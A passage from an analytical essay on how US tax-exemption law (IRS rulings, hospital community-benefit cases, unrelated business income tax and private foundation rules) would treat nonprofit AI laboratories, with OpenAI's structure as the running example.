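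He then had to interpret the exclusion for commercial work, which he called "odd and troublesome". Read literally, it would exclude nearly everything, because nobody had shown him any research to develop industry that a big company's own research department couldn't do. He therefore took the exclusion to cover routine work. Testing is routine if staff with little scientific training repeatedly check whether an item meets its specifications, but scientific if it tests a hypothesis. Designing a prototype, even for buns, could also be scientific.

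In *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1984), the Eighth Circuit affirmed the judgment after both sides appealed. It did so in a few paragraphs, treating the lower court's conclusions as findings of fact that were not clearly wrong, so it added little to that court's reading of the regulation.

IIT Research Institute, a nonprofit in Illinois, won a similar refund case in the U.S. Claims Court in 1985. The IRS had challenged 24 of its contracts. According to Quimbee's *IIT Research Institute v. United States*, those contracts were no different in nature or sophistication from 34 others that the IRS had reviewed and not challenged. Some sponsors could withhold proprietary information for short periods, but the institute published or presented substantially all of its findings. According to Begovic's *Illinois Institute of Technology Research Institute v. U.S*, witnesses testified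 that the institute wasn't commercializing any products.

The important difference for AI is how Sachs and the IRS decided whether work was commercial. Sachs looked at how much scientific skill a project needed, while the IRS, in its letters, looked at whether software companies do the same kind of work. Companies now do much of the most advanced AI research, so the IRS's approach could exclude almost all of it, while Sachs's would exclude only the routine part.

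A nonprofit AI laboratory still couldn't rely too heavily on these cases. Both concerned the tax on particular income, and the IRS didn't dispute either institute's status as a charity. Midwest Research Institute also won by showing that it served the Midwest. About 67% of its regular private projects with a known sponsor location were for sponsors in the six states it had set out to help. A laboratory that hopes to benefit all of humanity has no such region and would have to rely on publication or some other public benefit.

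An AI laboratory would also have to separate its research from its sales. Midwest Research Institute had developed a solid lubricant for the space program, and later charged companies to apply it to their parts. Sachs held that developing the lubricant was science but applying it was not, so the fees were taxable. He held the same for fees from renting out time on the institute's IBM computer. Selling access to a finished AI model looks a lot like applying the lubricant. The laboratory could reply that it learns from watching how customers use the model. Sachs did mention a ceramics foundation whose sales of measuring cones counted as related because they helped it improve ceramics. But the institute lost on the lubricant because it offered no evidence that the service had led to further research. An AI laboratory would need to show which findings came from watching its customers use the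 model.

### Where safety testing falls

Sachs's distinction between routine and scientific testing divides AI safety work. A team that investigates whether a model can deceive its overseers is testing a hypothesis, but one that runs the same 500 questions on every new version, to confirm that the refusal rate is still above 98%, is probably doing the ordinary testing that the regulation excludes. The routine check may prevent more harm, but it would do less to show that the laboratory is scientific.

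The same regulation lists "testing for public safety" as a separate exempt purpose, which includes testing consumer products such as electrical goods. An independent group that tested released AI models and published its findings might fit there. However, in 1968 the IRS refused exemption to an organization that mainly tested drugs for commercial pharmaceutical companies, and it cited that ruling against both the AI competition and the anti-censorship group. A nonprofit that AI developers paid to examine their unreleased models would look much like the drug tester. That is unfortunate, because only a test done before release can still lead a developer to delay the release.

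### Critics and defenders of the IRS

In *Open-Source Coders Who Benefit the Public Should Be Tax-Exempt* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025), tax attorney Andrew Leahey argues that the IRS treats open access as a defect. He notes that the IRS has accepted charities whose work is mainly paperwork, including one that bought historic buildings, attached legal restrictions to protect them, and resold them. A charity that publishes free textbooks doesn't lose its exemption because a commercial tutor downloads one. Gniady notes that NASA and the Defense Department also use open-source software, and wants the IRS to publish guidance so that applicants don't have to guess from heavily redacted letters.

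Both writers think licenses can deal with private benefit. Some open-source licenses, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, so a company can't release a closed version of the code. Leahey would limit charitable status to organizations that use such licenses. His proposal answers the IRS's concern about companies that profit from free code, but it wouldn't prevent misuse of a dangerous AI model, since a criminal could comply with the license.

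The IRS's main counterargument is that benefiting the public isn't enough, because ordinary commerce does that too. A company that uses free code saves the cost of writing or buying its own, and tax-deductible gifts would pay for part of that saving. The lawyer who defends the commerciality doctrine makes a compatible point about publishers, that a charity should do something a business would not. If giving away a useful product were enough, a software company could move its free version into a charity, collect deductible donations for it, and keep selling the paid version.

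That worry is reasonable for the AI competition, which had corporate sponsors and a host on its board, and for the July 2025 applicant, which planned to hire its founder's company. It is much less convincing for the anti-censorship group. Few businesses would give away tools to people whose governments forbid them, and the companies that might reuse the code seem incidental to that aim. The IRS's argument about charitable class is also too broad, because the regulation's definition of "charitable" includes the advancement of science, which naturally benefits the general public.

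### OpenAI's promise of openness

By contrast, the IRS recognized OpenAI as a charity in 2016, when it had nothing to sell. OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 is best known for the promise to work free of any need for a financial return, but that promise alone wouldn't have been enough for exemption. As the IRS told the anti-censorship group, an organization is not exempt merely because it isn't trying to make a profit.

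The promises about openness fit the regulation better. In the announcement, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. Publication is one of the regulation's examples of research that benefits the public, and sharing patents avoids the rule against keeping control of results. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

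OpenAI soon needed this flexibility. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019, while still solely a charity, it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

### Keeping results secret for safety

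The closest authority on this kind of secrecy is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), which concerns a scientific charity that does research for companies. The charity publishes some results promptly, waiting only long enough for the sponsor to apply for patents. At the sponsor's request, it keeps others secret or delays them much longer for business reasons. The IRS ruled that the promptly published research is in the public interest, but the withheld or delayed research is not and is therefore an unrelated business. Publication must also cover substantially all the findings that would be useful to the interested public.

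In the ruling's opening summary, the IRS rejected any significant delay in publication beyond the time needed to establish ownership, without mentioning motive. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous method could argue that the ruling is about trade secrets, since the IRS tied its reasoning to the sponsor's business interest. But the IRS also reasoned that research benefits the public because disclosure adds to scientific knowledge, and an unpublished method adds nothing, however good the reason for withholding it. The ruling allows a charity to hold back a paper while a patent application is prepared, but has no similar allowance for the time a software maker needs to repair a flaw that the paper would expose.

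If the laboratory failed this test by withholding one project out of fifty, the IRS would tax the income from that project and leave the exemption alone. Withholding the laboratory's main model is more serious because of the rule about keeping control of results. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. It isn't clear whether weights count as a "process", a "formula" or something a copyright covers, because the regulation is decades older than models of this kind. If they do, a laboratory that kept them private would have to show that it made them available in some other way.

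Selling access to every customer on the same terms might satisfy the regulation, which requires nondiscriminatory availability but not free copies. Screening customers and refusing those who seem dangerous makes the argument harder. Confidentiality has counted against other applicants. The IRS denied exemption in 2022 to an organization that planned a grain-processing plant for testing new technology, and Ezel's *Determination Letter 202242010* (2022) gives as one reason that private companies could keep their test results secret.

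Secrecy can prevent a laboratory from getting an exemption, although openness does not guarantee one, as the anti-censorship group found. A cautious laboratory could publish its findings about a model's dangers, along with any methods for reducing them, and withhold only the weights. It could study the most dangerous capabilities under a government contract, because research for a government is in the public interest even if nobody publishes it. It could also claim a charitable purpose instead of a scientific one, such as lessening the burdens of government. For that purpose, according to the IRS's 2023 letter, a government body would have to show that it regards the work as its own responsibility.

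The exception for exclusive licenses may also help. A laboratory with a new method for breaking into a widely used operating system could give it only to the company that maintains the system, and argue that no other arrangement would benefit the public. The drafters presumably had reluctant manufacturers in mind, not security risks, but the wording is broad enough to support the argument. The exception would not cover a laboratory that withheld the method from everyone.

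## Why fee-charging hospitals remain charities

A nonprofit AI laboratory that can't persuade the IRS that its work is science could argue instead that the service it sells is charitable in itself. Hospitals have made that argument successfully since 1969, although they charge for most of their services and often compete with companies. Researchers have compared nonprofit and for-profit hospitals for decades, so there is some evidence on whether legal form changes what an organization does.

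### From free care to community benefit

Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-185* (1956), a charitable hospital had to treat people who couldn't pay "to the extent of its financial ability". It could charge everyone else, and it could keep its exemption even in a year when it gave little free care. But it couldn't turn away patients who needed hospital care and couldn't pay. Unpaid bills didn't count as charity if the hospital had expected everyone to pay.

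In the 1960s Congress created Medicare, which mainly insures older people, and Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes. According to Colombo's *The Role of Access in Charitable Tax Exemption*, Robert Bromberg, a young IRS lawyer, thought these programs had made the free-care rule obsolete. Bromberg wrote its replacement, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 69-545* (1969), which compares two unnamed hospitals.

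The IRS ruled that Hospital A was a charity. The hospital had 250 beds, a board of prominent citizens, and a medical staff open to any qualified doctor in the area. Its emergency room treated everyone, but otherwise it ordinarily admitted only patients who could pay and referred the rest to another hospital. It usually ended the year with a surplus, which it spent on its buildings, patient care, training and research.

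Five doctors sold Hospital B, which had 60 beds, to a nonprofit that they controlled. In five years they gave staff privileges to only four other doctors. They rented offices from the hospital for less than local rents, and the hospital told ambulances to take emergencies elsewhere. The IRS ruled that it still operated for the benefit of its former owners.

The reasoning behind the first ruling is now called the community benefit standard. Under this standard, promoting health is a charitable purpose even if the hospital doesn't serve poor people, as long as it serves a group large enough for the community to benefit. The IRS was stricter with the organizer of AI competitions, which it told in 2024 that the general public is not a charitable class.

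The IRS still uses the 1969 factors, and no single one decides a case. An emergency room open to everyone weighs heavily in a hospital's favor, but an eye or cancer hospital can qualify without one. Hospitals no longer have to provide free care, though doing so remains a significant sign of charity. The factors cover who has access to the hospital, who governs it, and where its surplus goes, but not how many patients die.

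People who said exempt hospitals had refused to treat them sued to restore the old rule. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal, and in 1976 the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they had no standing, meaning no right to bring it.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added section 501(r) to the tax code, which requires a charitable hospital to assess its community's health needs every three years and have a written policy on financial assistance. The hospital must also limit what it charges patients who qualify for that assistance, and try to find out whether a patient qualifies before taking harsh steps to collect a debt. Section 501(r) sets no minimum amount of free care, though critics, including members of Congress, want one. Health Progress, a magazine published by the Catholic hospitals' association, replied in spring 2026 that the standard had survived similar criticism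 for more than 55 years.

### Why health plans failed the test

The courts have been stricter with health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which provide or arrange medical care for a fixed fee paid in advance. The Third Circuit's *Geisinger Health Plan v. Comm* (1993) concerned an HMO in rural Pennsylvania that belonged to a nonprofit hospital system. It had more than 70,000 paying subscribers, 23% of whom lived in areas short of medical care. It planned to subsidize the fees of about 35 people who couldn't afford them. The subsidies had not started, because the plan was losing money and, it said, donors wouldn't give until they knew that their gifts were deductible.

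The court held that the plan was not a charity on its own because it benefited "no one but its subscribers". Requiring people to join before they could get any service suggested that the plan operated mainly to promote itself. The court contrasted it with Sound Health Association, an HMO that had won its exemption in the Tax Court in 1978. Sound Health spent only $158.50 on subsidized fees, but its clinic treated emergency patients whether or not they had joined, and it gave some free care and health education to nonmembers.

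The Tenth Circuit went further in *IHC Health Plans, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2003), requiring a health care organization to make its services available to everyone in the community and also provide some additional "plus". The largest of the three plans had enrolled about a fifth of Utah's population and about half of the Utahans in Medicaid managed care, but Judge Tacha wrote that selling to a broad part of the public is as consistent with wanting to maximize profit as with having a charitable purpose.

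The court said the plus must either support the work of government-funded institutions or be something the community would probably not get without the subsidy. Free or below-cost care can qualify, as can an emergency room open to all or a surplus spent on research and training. A discount doesn't count for much, because businesses offer discounts too. The benefit must also be large enough to create a "strong inference" that helping the public is the organization's primary purpose.

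Both systems also argued that their plans were an integral part of hospitals that were already exempt. IHC lost partly because independent doctors provided about 80% of its subscribers' physician services. Geisinger also lost on this argument, in a second round of litigation, although its subscribers got most of their care within its system.

The Tenth Circuit's test comes closer than the commerciality factors to detecting safety work, because a judge must look for benefits to people who aren't customers. Like IHC, an AI laboratory with millions of subscribers would prove little by that number alone. A free version of its model might help, but a court could see it as a way to recruit paying users. A published method for stopping models from helping with cyberattacks would be better evidence, since it protects people who never use the laboratory's products and competitors can copy it for free.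 The court observed in a footnote that providing such public goods on a large enough scale arguably shows that an organization is responding to something other than the market.

The scale of a laboratory's charity is hard to show. The laboratory in the earlier example spent $5 million on testing a model and lost $15 million in sales while it held the model back. A judge would easily see the $5 million, but commercial developers test their models too. The lost sales are better evidence of a charitable motive, yet the laboratory didn't give that money to anyone. If the delay prevented a disaster, nobody could identify the people it saved, whereas Geisinger could count the 35 people it subsidized.

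### Stricter tests for property tax

A hospital that satisfies the IRS can still owe local property tax, because each state decides what counts as charity. The best-known example is the Illinois Supreme Court's *Provena Covenant Medical Center v. Department of Revenue* (2010). The hospital, in Urbana, was exempt from federal income tax through its parent, Provena Hospitals. In 2002 it gave free or discounted care that cost it $831,724, about 0.7% of its revenue and less than the roughly $1.1 million in property tax at stake. Only 302 of its 110,000 admissions received any charity discount.

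The hospital spent $813,694 on advertising that year, almost as much as it spent on charity. None of the advertisements mentioned free care, although nearly 20,000 people in the county had no health coverage. The hospital billed uninsured patients at its full list price, which was more than twice what their treatment cost, so it could give a patient a 50% discount and still make a profit.

Justice Karmeier's opinion treated charity as a gift. The hospital billed everyone, used collection agencies to pursue unpaid bills, and reduced a bill only after the patient had proved poverty. He thought these reductions were hardly different from a business writing off bad debts. He also required proof that the hospital had relieved local governments of some burden, and found none. The hospital calculated that Medicare and Medicaid had paid it $10.5 million less than it cost to treat their patients,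 but he regarded these patients as paying ones.

That reading of charity never became binding because only three of the court's seven members adopted it, according to Jones Day's *Provena Covenant Medical Center v. Department of Revenue* (2010). All five justices who took part did agree that the exemption was not proper for 2002. Illinois legislators later passed a law that EY's *Illinois high court finds statutory charitable use property tax exemption constitutional* (2018) describes. Under it, a hospital can qualify if the value of certain services in a year at least equals its estimated property tax, though it must still meet the state constitution's requirement of charitable use. On 2002 figures, Provena's free care alone would have fallen $268,276 short.

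An arithmetic test is easy to check, and a charity knows in advance what it has to do to pass. A hospital knows what an operation costs, but there is no comparable figure for an avoided cyberattack. Such a test would therefore work badly for AI safety unless legislators first agreed on which precautions count and what each is worth.

The Tax Court of New Jersey's *AHS Hospital Corp. v. Town of Morristown* (2015) was mainly about the hospital's ties to businesses rather than free care. State law denied the exemption to property that its owner used for profit, and Judge Bianco found that the hospital had mixed its work with that of businesses. Private doctors treated patients there and kept their fees. The hospital covered losses at for-profit medical practices it owned, lent money to related and unrelated companies, and guaranteed a $10 million line of credit for its parent's insurance company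 in the Cayman Islands. Some executives served on the boards of both lender and borrower, and the judge didn't believe such loans could be negotiated at arm's length. He also ruled against the hospital on executive pay, according to Day Pitney. The parent company's chief executive had received about $5 million in 2005.

The Hilltop Institute reported that only the auditorium, the fitness center and the visitors' garage stayed exempt. The hospital settled for $15.5 million and agreed to pay roughly $1 million a year from then on, according to Horty Springer's *AHS Hosp. Corp. v. Town of Morristown* (2015).

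Judge Bianco praised the hospital's care and wrote that it would clearly have won if quality of care were the test. A safe AI developer could lose under the same rule, for reasons unrelated to safety. His doubts about shared executives are more useful here. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and a judge who shared his doubts would question how hard the two boards would bargain with each other over a delay. But putting its own people on the company's board is one of the main ways a charity can control a company.

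### Do nonprofit hospitals behave differently?

Colombo's 2004 article reviews the studies available then. When researchers excluded government and major research hospitals, they generally found that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in similar places provided similar amounts of uncompensated care, offered a similar range of services and were of about the same quality. One of these studies, by McClellan and Staiger, found that nonprofits did slightly better at treating elderly heart patients. It also found some evidence that for-profits did better within particular markets, and very large differences among hospitals of the same type.

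Jill Horwitz, a law professor, disagreed in part. Her 2003 study found that nonprofit hospitals offered more of the unprofitable services that poor patients typically need than similar for-profit hospitals, but fewer than government hospitals. Norton and Staiger (1994) found that for-profit hospitals tend to locate where more people are insured. A for-profit hospital can therefore match its nonprofit neighbor's free care and still belong to a chain that avoids poor areas. Studies that compare only hospitals in the same place miss that difference.

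The best-known comparison of death rates is a meta-analysis by Devereaux and colleagues (2002), which pooled fifteen observational studies covering more than 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients. After adjusting for differences among patients, they found that adults' risk of death was about 2% higher in for-profit hospitals. If 500 of every 10,000 patients died in nonprofit hospitals, about 510 would die in for-profit ones. That difference adds up to many deaths across a whole country, but it is small enough that unmeasured differences among patients could account for it.

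Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) studied a change in California's payment rules that made some poor patients profitable to treat. Nonprofit hospitals responded to this incentive as strongly as for-profit ones did. This makes it doubtful that nonprofit managers had been treating poor patients for charitable reasons.

Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) followed 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 and compared them with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. They found no difference in the change in death rates, or in the share of poor patients treated. Following the same hospitals over time is better than comparing different ones, although hospitals that convert are not a random sample.

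Colombo attributes the similarity to how hospitals are paid. Since the early 1980s, private insurers and the government have cut their payments so far that hospitals have little profit from insured patients to spend on uninsured ones. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded by controlling costs and competing for patients who could pay. The community benefit standard gave nonprofits almost no reason to do otherwise, because a hospital that accepted every paying patient was already doing much of what the IRS wanted.

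The standard also let some hospitals receive more in tax relief than they provided in uncompensated care. In a 2007 article that the Illinois court cited, Colombo reported that this was true of as many as three-quarters of nonprofit hospitals, if bad debts are not counted as care. In an example from the 2004 article, a company provides $1 million of uncompensated care and pays $3 million in tax, while a nonprofit provides $1.5 million of care and pays no tax, so the nonprofit contributes $2.5 million less.

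Ownership seems to have affected which services hospitals offered and where they operated more than how well they treated admitted patients. For an AI developer, the equivalent of an unprofitable hospital service would be safety work that customers don't notice. Horwitz's result gives some reason to expect a nonprofit to do more of this work than a for-profit would, and Duggan's gives reason to expect the difference to shrink when large sums are at stake.

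Hospitals are a poor guide to how OpenAI's change of form will affect safety, though the conversion study might suggest it will make little difference. A bad hospital mostly harms its own patients. They, their doctors and their insurers can complain or go elsewhere, and researchers can count the deaths. An AI model may harm people who have never dealt with its developer. That harm may be rare and on a large scale, so an average over ordinary years would not reveal the risk. The converted hospitals had probably also been behaving much like businesses already, so they had less to change.

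Hospitals of every legal form also operate under the same outside rules. Provena's emergency room treated everyone partly because state and federal law required it to, and for-profit emergency rooms had the same duty. The similarity between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals may therefore be as much evidence that these rules work as that ownership doesn't matter. If so, a duty on every AI developer would do more for safety than a tax test for charities alone.

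### Colombo's access test

Colombo thinks the Tenth Circuit was right to require a "plus" but failed to say what it should be. He proposes asking whether the organization widens access. It could do this by serving people whom businesses and the government neglect, or by offering everyone something that businesses don't provide.

He would require the organization to have a written plan, approved by its board, that names the gap it means to fill and sets benchmarks. It would also have to show that it does substantially more than comparable businesses and devotes a substantial part of its resources to the task, though he sets no percentage. Access would have to be a genuine primary goal, not a "sideshow" to a commercial enterprise.

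The test would change the outcome of some cases. A rural hospital that would close without its exemption would keep it, while a similar hospital in a city full of for-profit competitors might not. Geisinger would probably have won because it had subscribers in areas short of doctors. The Federation Pharmacy would probably have won too, because its founders opened it only after a discount arrangement with a commercial pharmacy had failed. Colombo considers that failure the best evidence in the case, since it showed that the founders had tried the market first.

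Parts of this would suit a cautious AI laboratory. The comparison with businesses is the most useful, because a judge would have to find out what commercial developers spend on testing and how long they delay releasing their models, and would credit the laboratory only for doing more. The laboratory could also argue that independent research into dangerous capabilities is a service nobody sells.

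The test is about access, so a laboratory that kept a dangerous model from the public would be narrowing access. Colombo also accepts that the first organization to serve a neglected area might win an exemption that the second and third would not. He thinks this kind of race is good, and he is probably right about clinics in a rural county. Among AI laboratories, the same rule would reward whichever one first released a new capability to the public, and a laboratory that paused to test its model could come second and get no exemption.

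## Universities, side income and how much of a company a charity may own

Since 1950 the IRS has had a milder response to a charity's side business than taking away its exemption. Under the unrelated business income tax (UBIT), the charity keeps its exemption and pays income tax on the profit from a business that doesn't fit its mission.

Universities were a large part of the reason for the tax. *Unfair Business Competition and the Tax on Income Destined for Charity* (Sharpe, 1996) describes how charities short of money went into business in the early twentieth century, and how universities did so faster after the Second World War. Courts let them keep the profits tax-free because the money went to charity, regardless of how they earned it. The best-known example is the macaroni maker C. F. Mueller, whose profits supported New York University's law school. Universities also often bought buildings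 with borrowed money, leased them back to the sellers, and repaid the loans out of untaxed rent.

Congress responded with the Revenue Act of 1950, which ended the tax exemption of companies that existed only to pass their profits to a charity, taxed the unrelated businesses that charities ran themselves, and taxed some of the rent from the leasebacks. The main complaint was unfair competition with businesses that paid tax, although Sharpe notes that several commentators doubt the untaxed businesses had any real advantage.

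### What counts as unrelated

A charity owes unrelated business income tax only if three things are true. The activity must be a trade or business, which usually means selling goods or services for income. The charity must carry it on regularly, so a food stall at a yearly fair doesn't count. And the business must not be substantially related to the charity's mission. Needing the profit to pay for the mission doesn't make a business related.

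The test in the 1967 Treasury regulations is whether the activity itself has a substantial causal link to the exempt purpose. Under the 1958 regulations, the test was the charity's main motive. Sharpe complains that many courts recite the 1967 standard and then apply the older one, treating profit as a sign that the business is unrelated.

One activity can also be partly taxable. The IRS's *Update on Unrelated Business Taxable Income*, a training text from the late 1980s, discusses the American Hospital Association, a tax-exempt trade association whose journal earned about $1.7 million a year from advertising and about $100,000 from subscriptions. Half the copies went free to people in the hospital industry, because a larger readership attracted advertisers. The advertising income was taxable even though the articles served the association's purpose. If a charity ran a free AI tutor with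 advertisements, the same rule would presumably tax the advertising but not the tutoring.

The nonprofit laboratory in the earlier example made a surplus of $3.6 million a year from selling access to its models. If the IRS treated those sales as unrelated, the laboratory would owe 21% of that, or $756,000. In the year the laboratory held back a model for testing, it lost $16.4 million on those sales, so it would owe nothing and could set the loss against later profits. The tax therefore slightly reduces the cost of a delay, as it would the cost of a failed advertising campaign. Paying the tax wouldn't secure the laboratory's exemption, because the laboratory would still have to pass the operational test.

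### Income that escapes the tax

Congress excluded most passive income from UBIT, so a charity generally doesn't pay it on dividends, interest, royalties or gains from selling shares, unless it borrowed to buy the asset. Dividends are the easiest exclusion to justify, because the company has already paid corporate tax on the profit. That reasoning doesn't apply to royalties, which the company paying them can deduct as a cost.

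If a charity owns more than half of a company, the interest, rent and royalties it receives from the company are taxable to the extent that they reduced the company's unrelated profit. Suppose a charity owns all of a company that earns $100 million from an unrelated business, and licenses its name to the company for a $100 million royalty. Without this rule, the company would deduct the royalty and report no profit, the charity would exclude it from its taxable income, and neither would pay tax. Under the rule, the charity owes $21 million. Dividends aren't covered because the company can't deduct them.

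This rule defines control of a partnership by shares of profit or capital, and the power to manage doesn't count. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the charity answered that it had no controlled entity under the rule, although it governed the whole group of companies. The answer may have changed since the recapitalization, because for a corporation the rule counts votes as well as value, and the Foundation appoints the company's entire board. If its special class of stock counts as more than half the votes, the Foundation would owe tax on any royalties from the company, despite owning only about a quarter of it.

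The royalty exclusion gives a charity a tax reason to let another company run the business. A laboratory that sells access to its own model may owe tax on the profit, while one that licenses the model to an independent company for royalties owes none. The laboratory may still be able to keep some say over safety. In a 1981 ruling about product endorsements, the IRS accepted that a licensor could keep the right to approve the quality of licensed products and still treat its income as royalties. A license that let the laboratory block a release until the model passed certain tests looks similar. But if the laboratory's staff ran the tests for the company, the IRS could treat part of the payment as a fee for services, which is not a royalty.

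Research income has its own exclusions, which favor universities. A university or hospital can exclude income from research it does for anyone, including a private company. Other charities can exclude income from research for a government, but they can exclude other research income only if they operate primarily to do fundamental research and make the results freely available to the public. An AI developer could therefore pay a university to study an unreleased model in confidence, and the university would owe no UBIT on the fee. An independent nonprofit that did the same work in secret might owe tax on it. Both would have to show that the work was research and not routine testing, the distinction that decided the bun machine case.

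### Patents, professors and Princeton

Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities have been able to own the inventions they make with federal money. The Act requires a university to share royalties with the inventor and to spend what remains, after expenses, on research or education. A federal agency can require the university to license an invention more widely if nobody is putting it to use, or if the public has health or safety needs that the current license doesn't meet. Safety can therefore be a reason under the Act to spread an invention, such as a vaccine in short supply, but the Act has no matching provision for an invention that is too dangerous to spread.

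The chemist Edward Taylor did the research at Princeton University that led to the cancer drug Alimta, which Eli Lilly sold. The university's patent royalties exceeded $100 million in some years, and it shared part of the money with Taylor and other faculty inventors. In 2011 a group of local residents sued over Princeton's exemption from property tax, which they said raised their own bills. They argued that the university was distributing profits by sharing patent income with its professors.

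The federal exclusion for royalties was no defense, because state law governs property tax. The case went to Judge Bianco, who also ruled against the Morristown hospital in 2015 under the same New Jersey rule about property used for profit. He refused to dismiss the residents' suit and later put the burden of proof on the university. Princeton settled in October 2016, shortly before trial, for a little over $18 million. More than half went to help lower-income homeowners with their property taxes, and the university kept its exemption.

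The settlement left the legal question open. The residents had a point about incentives, but their legal argument was awkward because federal law requires universities to share royalties on federally funded inventions with the inventors. A professor who receives a third of the royalties on a product that sells well would lose money if the university suspended the license to investigate a danger. The university's own share goes back into research, but the nondistribution constraint doesn't remove the inventor's financial interest. Researchers at a nonprofit AI laboratory that shared royalties in the same way would also have a financial reason to want an early release.

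### Mozilla's search money

The Mozilla Foundation's dispute was about federal tax. Its Firefox browser sent users' searches to Google and other search engines, which paid for the traffic. Mozilla's revenue rose from about $6 million in 2004 to about $53 million in 2005, nearly all of it from these payments. The Foundation treated the payments it received as royalties. In August 2005 it set up a taxable subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, to develop Firefox and take over the search deals.

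The IRS later audited the Foundation and disputed how it had treated the search income. One could reasonably see the payments as royalties for a place in the browser, or as fees for delivering customers, which are closer to advertising. Mozilla settled in 2012 for $1.5 million. No court ruled on whether money from search engines is a royalty, so a charity that put a company's product in front of its AI model's users couldn't be confident that payments for doing so would count as royalties.

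Mozilla's solution, moving the business into a taxable corporation, was more influential than its dispute with the IRS. The Foundation accepted an ordinary corporate tax bill and no longer had to explain to the agency how each new deal served its mission. OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale.

### The same stake, taxed three ways

Leaving state tax aside, suppose a charity owns 26% of a business that earns $1 billion a year before tax and pays out everything it can.

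If the business is a corporation, it pays 21% in corporate tax, or $210 million. The charity receives 26% of the remaining $790 million, which is $205.4 million, and owes no tax on it because dividends are excluded.

If the business is a partnership, it pays no income tax itself, and each partner is responsible for any tax on its own share. The charity keeps all of its $260 million share if the business is substantially related to its mission. Otherwise it pays 21% in UBIT and keeps $205.4 million, the same as it would from the corporation.

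Suppose the business holds back a flawed model for three months and its profit falls by $300 million, as in the example at the start of the comparison of legal forms.

| Form of the business | Charity keeps in a normal year | Charity keeps in the year of the delay | Cost of the delay to the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | $205.4 million | $143.8 million | $61.6 million |
| Partnership, related business | $260 million | $182 million | $78 million |
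| Partnership, unrelated business | $205.4 million | $143.8 million | $61.6 million |

This calculation doesn't take safety into account. The figures would be the same if the business had lost the $300 million because of a strike, and a business that released the flawed model on time would give its charity the normal year's income. The rows differ only because of tax. A charity in an untaxed partnership bears all of its share of the loss, while in the other two cases the government bears 21% of it by collecting less tax.

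OpenAI arranged its companies so that the last row of the table would not apply. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a schedule from its tax return for 2021, lists a partnership, OpenAI LP, and below it a company taxed as a corporation. By 2024 there were three partnerships and nine corporations. Such a corporation pays its own tax and normally passes money up to the charity as dividends. OpenAI told the IRS that it had arranged its subsidiaries so that their activities "would not flow through to the Organization". It reported no unrelated business income for 2024, and its companies allocated it no income or loss, which is unsurprising because the business expected a large loss that year.

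According to Taylor, the main business is now itself a corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's stake therefore belongs in the first row, and for UBIT purposes nobody has to decide whether selling access to ChatGPT furthers the charity's mission. That question would arise if the business were a partnership. In the example, $54.6 million a year would depend on the charity showing that the sales themselves contributed to its purpose, and the IRS would have reason to look closely because it has called much ordinary software work commercial. This wouldn't be a safety review, and the charity could win by showing that the product was useful, but it would have to explain how the business served its mission, which the corporate form doesn't require.

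### Public charities and private foundations

Tax law divides 501(c)(3) organizations into public charities and private foundations. An organization is a private foundation unless it shows otherwise. Churches, schools and hospitals are public charities because of what they do. Many others qualify because they draw their money from many people, who can stop giving if they dislike what they see. A typical private foundation lives on one family's or one company's fortune, so Congress put it under stricter rules in 1969:

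- It must pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year for charitable purposes.
- It pays a tax of 1.39% on its net investment income.
- It may not do business with its insiders, with few exceptions, even at a fair price.
- It and its insiders together may usually own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit is 35% if unrelated people control the company.

A foundation that goes over the ownership limit pays a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and 200% if it still doesn't sell it. Congress made an exception in 2018 for foundations like the one that owns the food company Newman's Own, but the foundation must own all of the voting stock. A public charity generally has no such limit and may own all of a company.

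Organizations usually prove public status by passing the public support test, which requires at least a third of their support over five years to come from the public or from government. Gifts from any one donor count as public only up to 2% of total support, but this cap does not apply to gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities. An organization with at least 10% public support can still pass if other facts, such as a board that represents the community, show that it is publicly supported.

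The limit on business holdings addresses a problem much like OpenAI's. A foundation whose managers also run a company may neglect its charitable work to look after the company. But a charity that could own only a fifth of an AI developer, with insiders' shares counted toward that limit, would find it harder to stop the developer from doing something dangerous.

### Which one the OpenAI Foundation is

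The OpenAI Foundation claims to be a public charity based on its public support. In its 2024 return, signed in November 2025, it reported $7,693,730 in gifts and $1,175,096 in investment income for the five years from 2020. Gifts made up 86.75% of its support, far above the required third. It reported no gifts over the 2% limit, which was about $177,000. Either dozens of donors gave modest amounts, or the large gifts came from other public charities or governments.

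The test measures income over five years. The founders' large early gifts fell outside that period, and a stake in OpenAI's business doesn't count as support even if its value rises. So $7.7 million in gifts determined the status of an organization that held $140.2 billion in equity a year later.

After OpenAI's recapitalization, commentators speculated that the change had turned its nonprofit into a private foundation. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. She also has concerns about some of the rules that apply to both kinds of organization.

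The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that the Foundation is therefore exempt from the 5% payout rule. Five percent of its $140.2 billion in equity would be about $7 billion a year. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to the tax filing described by Slashdot. The Chronicle says critics contrast it with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk but has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. The payout rule would not require any of the money to go to safety. In 2024, without being required to, the OpenAI charity gave $7.6 million in grants, about $6.3 million of it for research on AI safety and alignment, mostly at universities.

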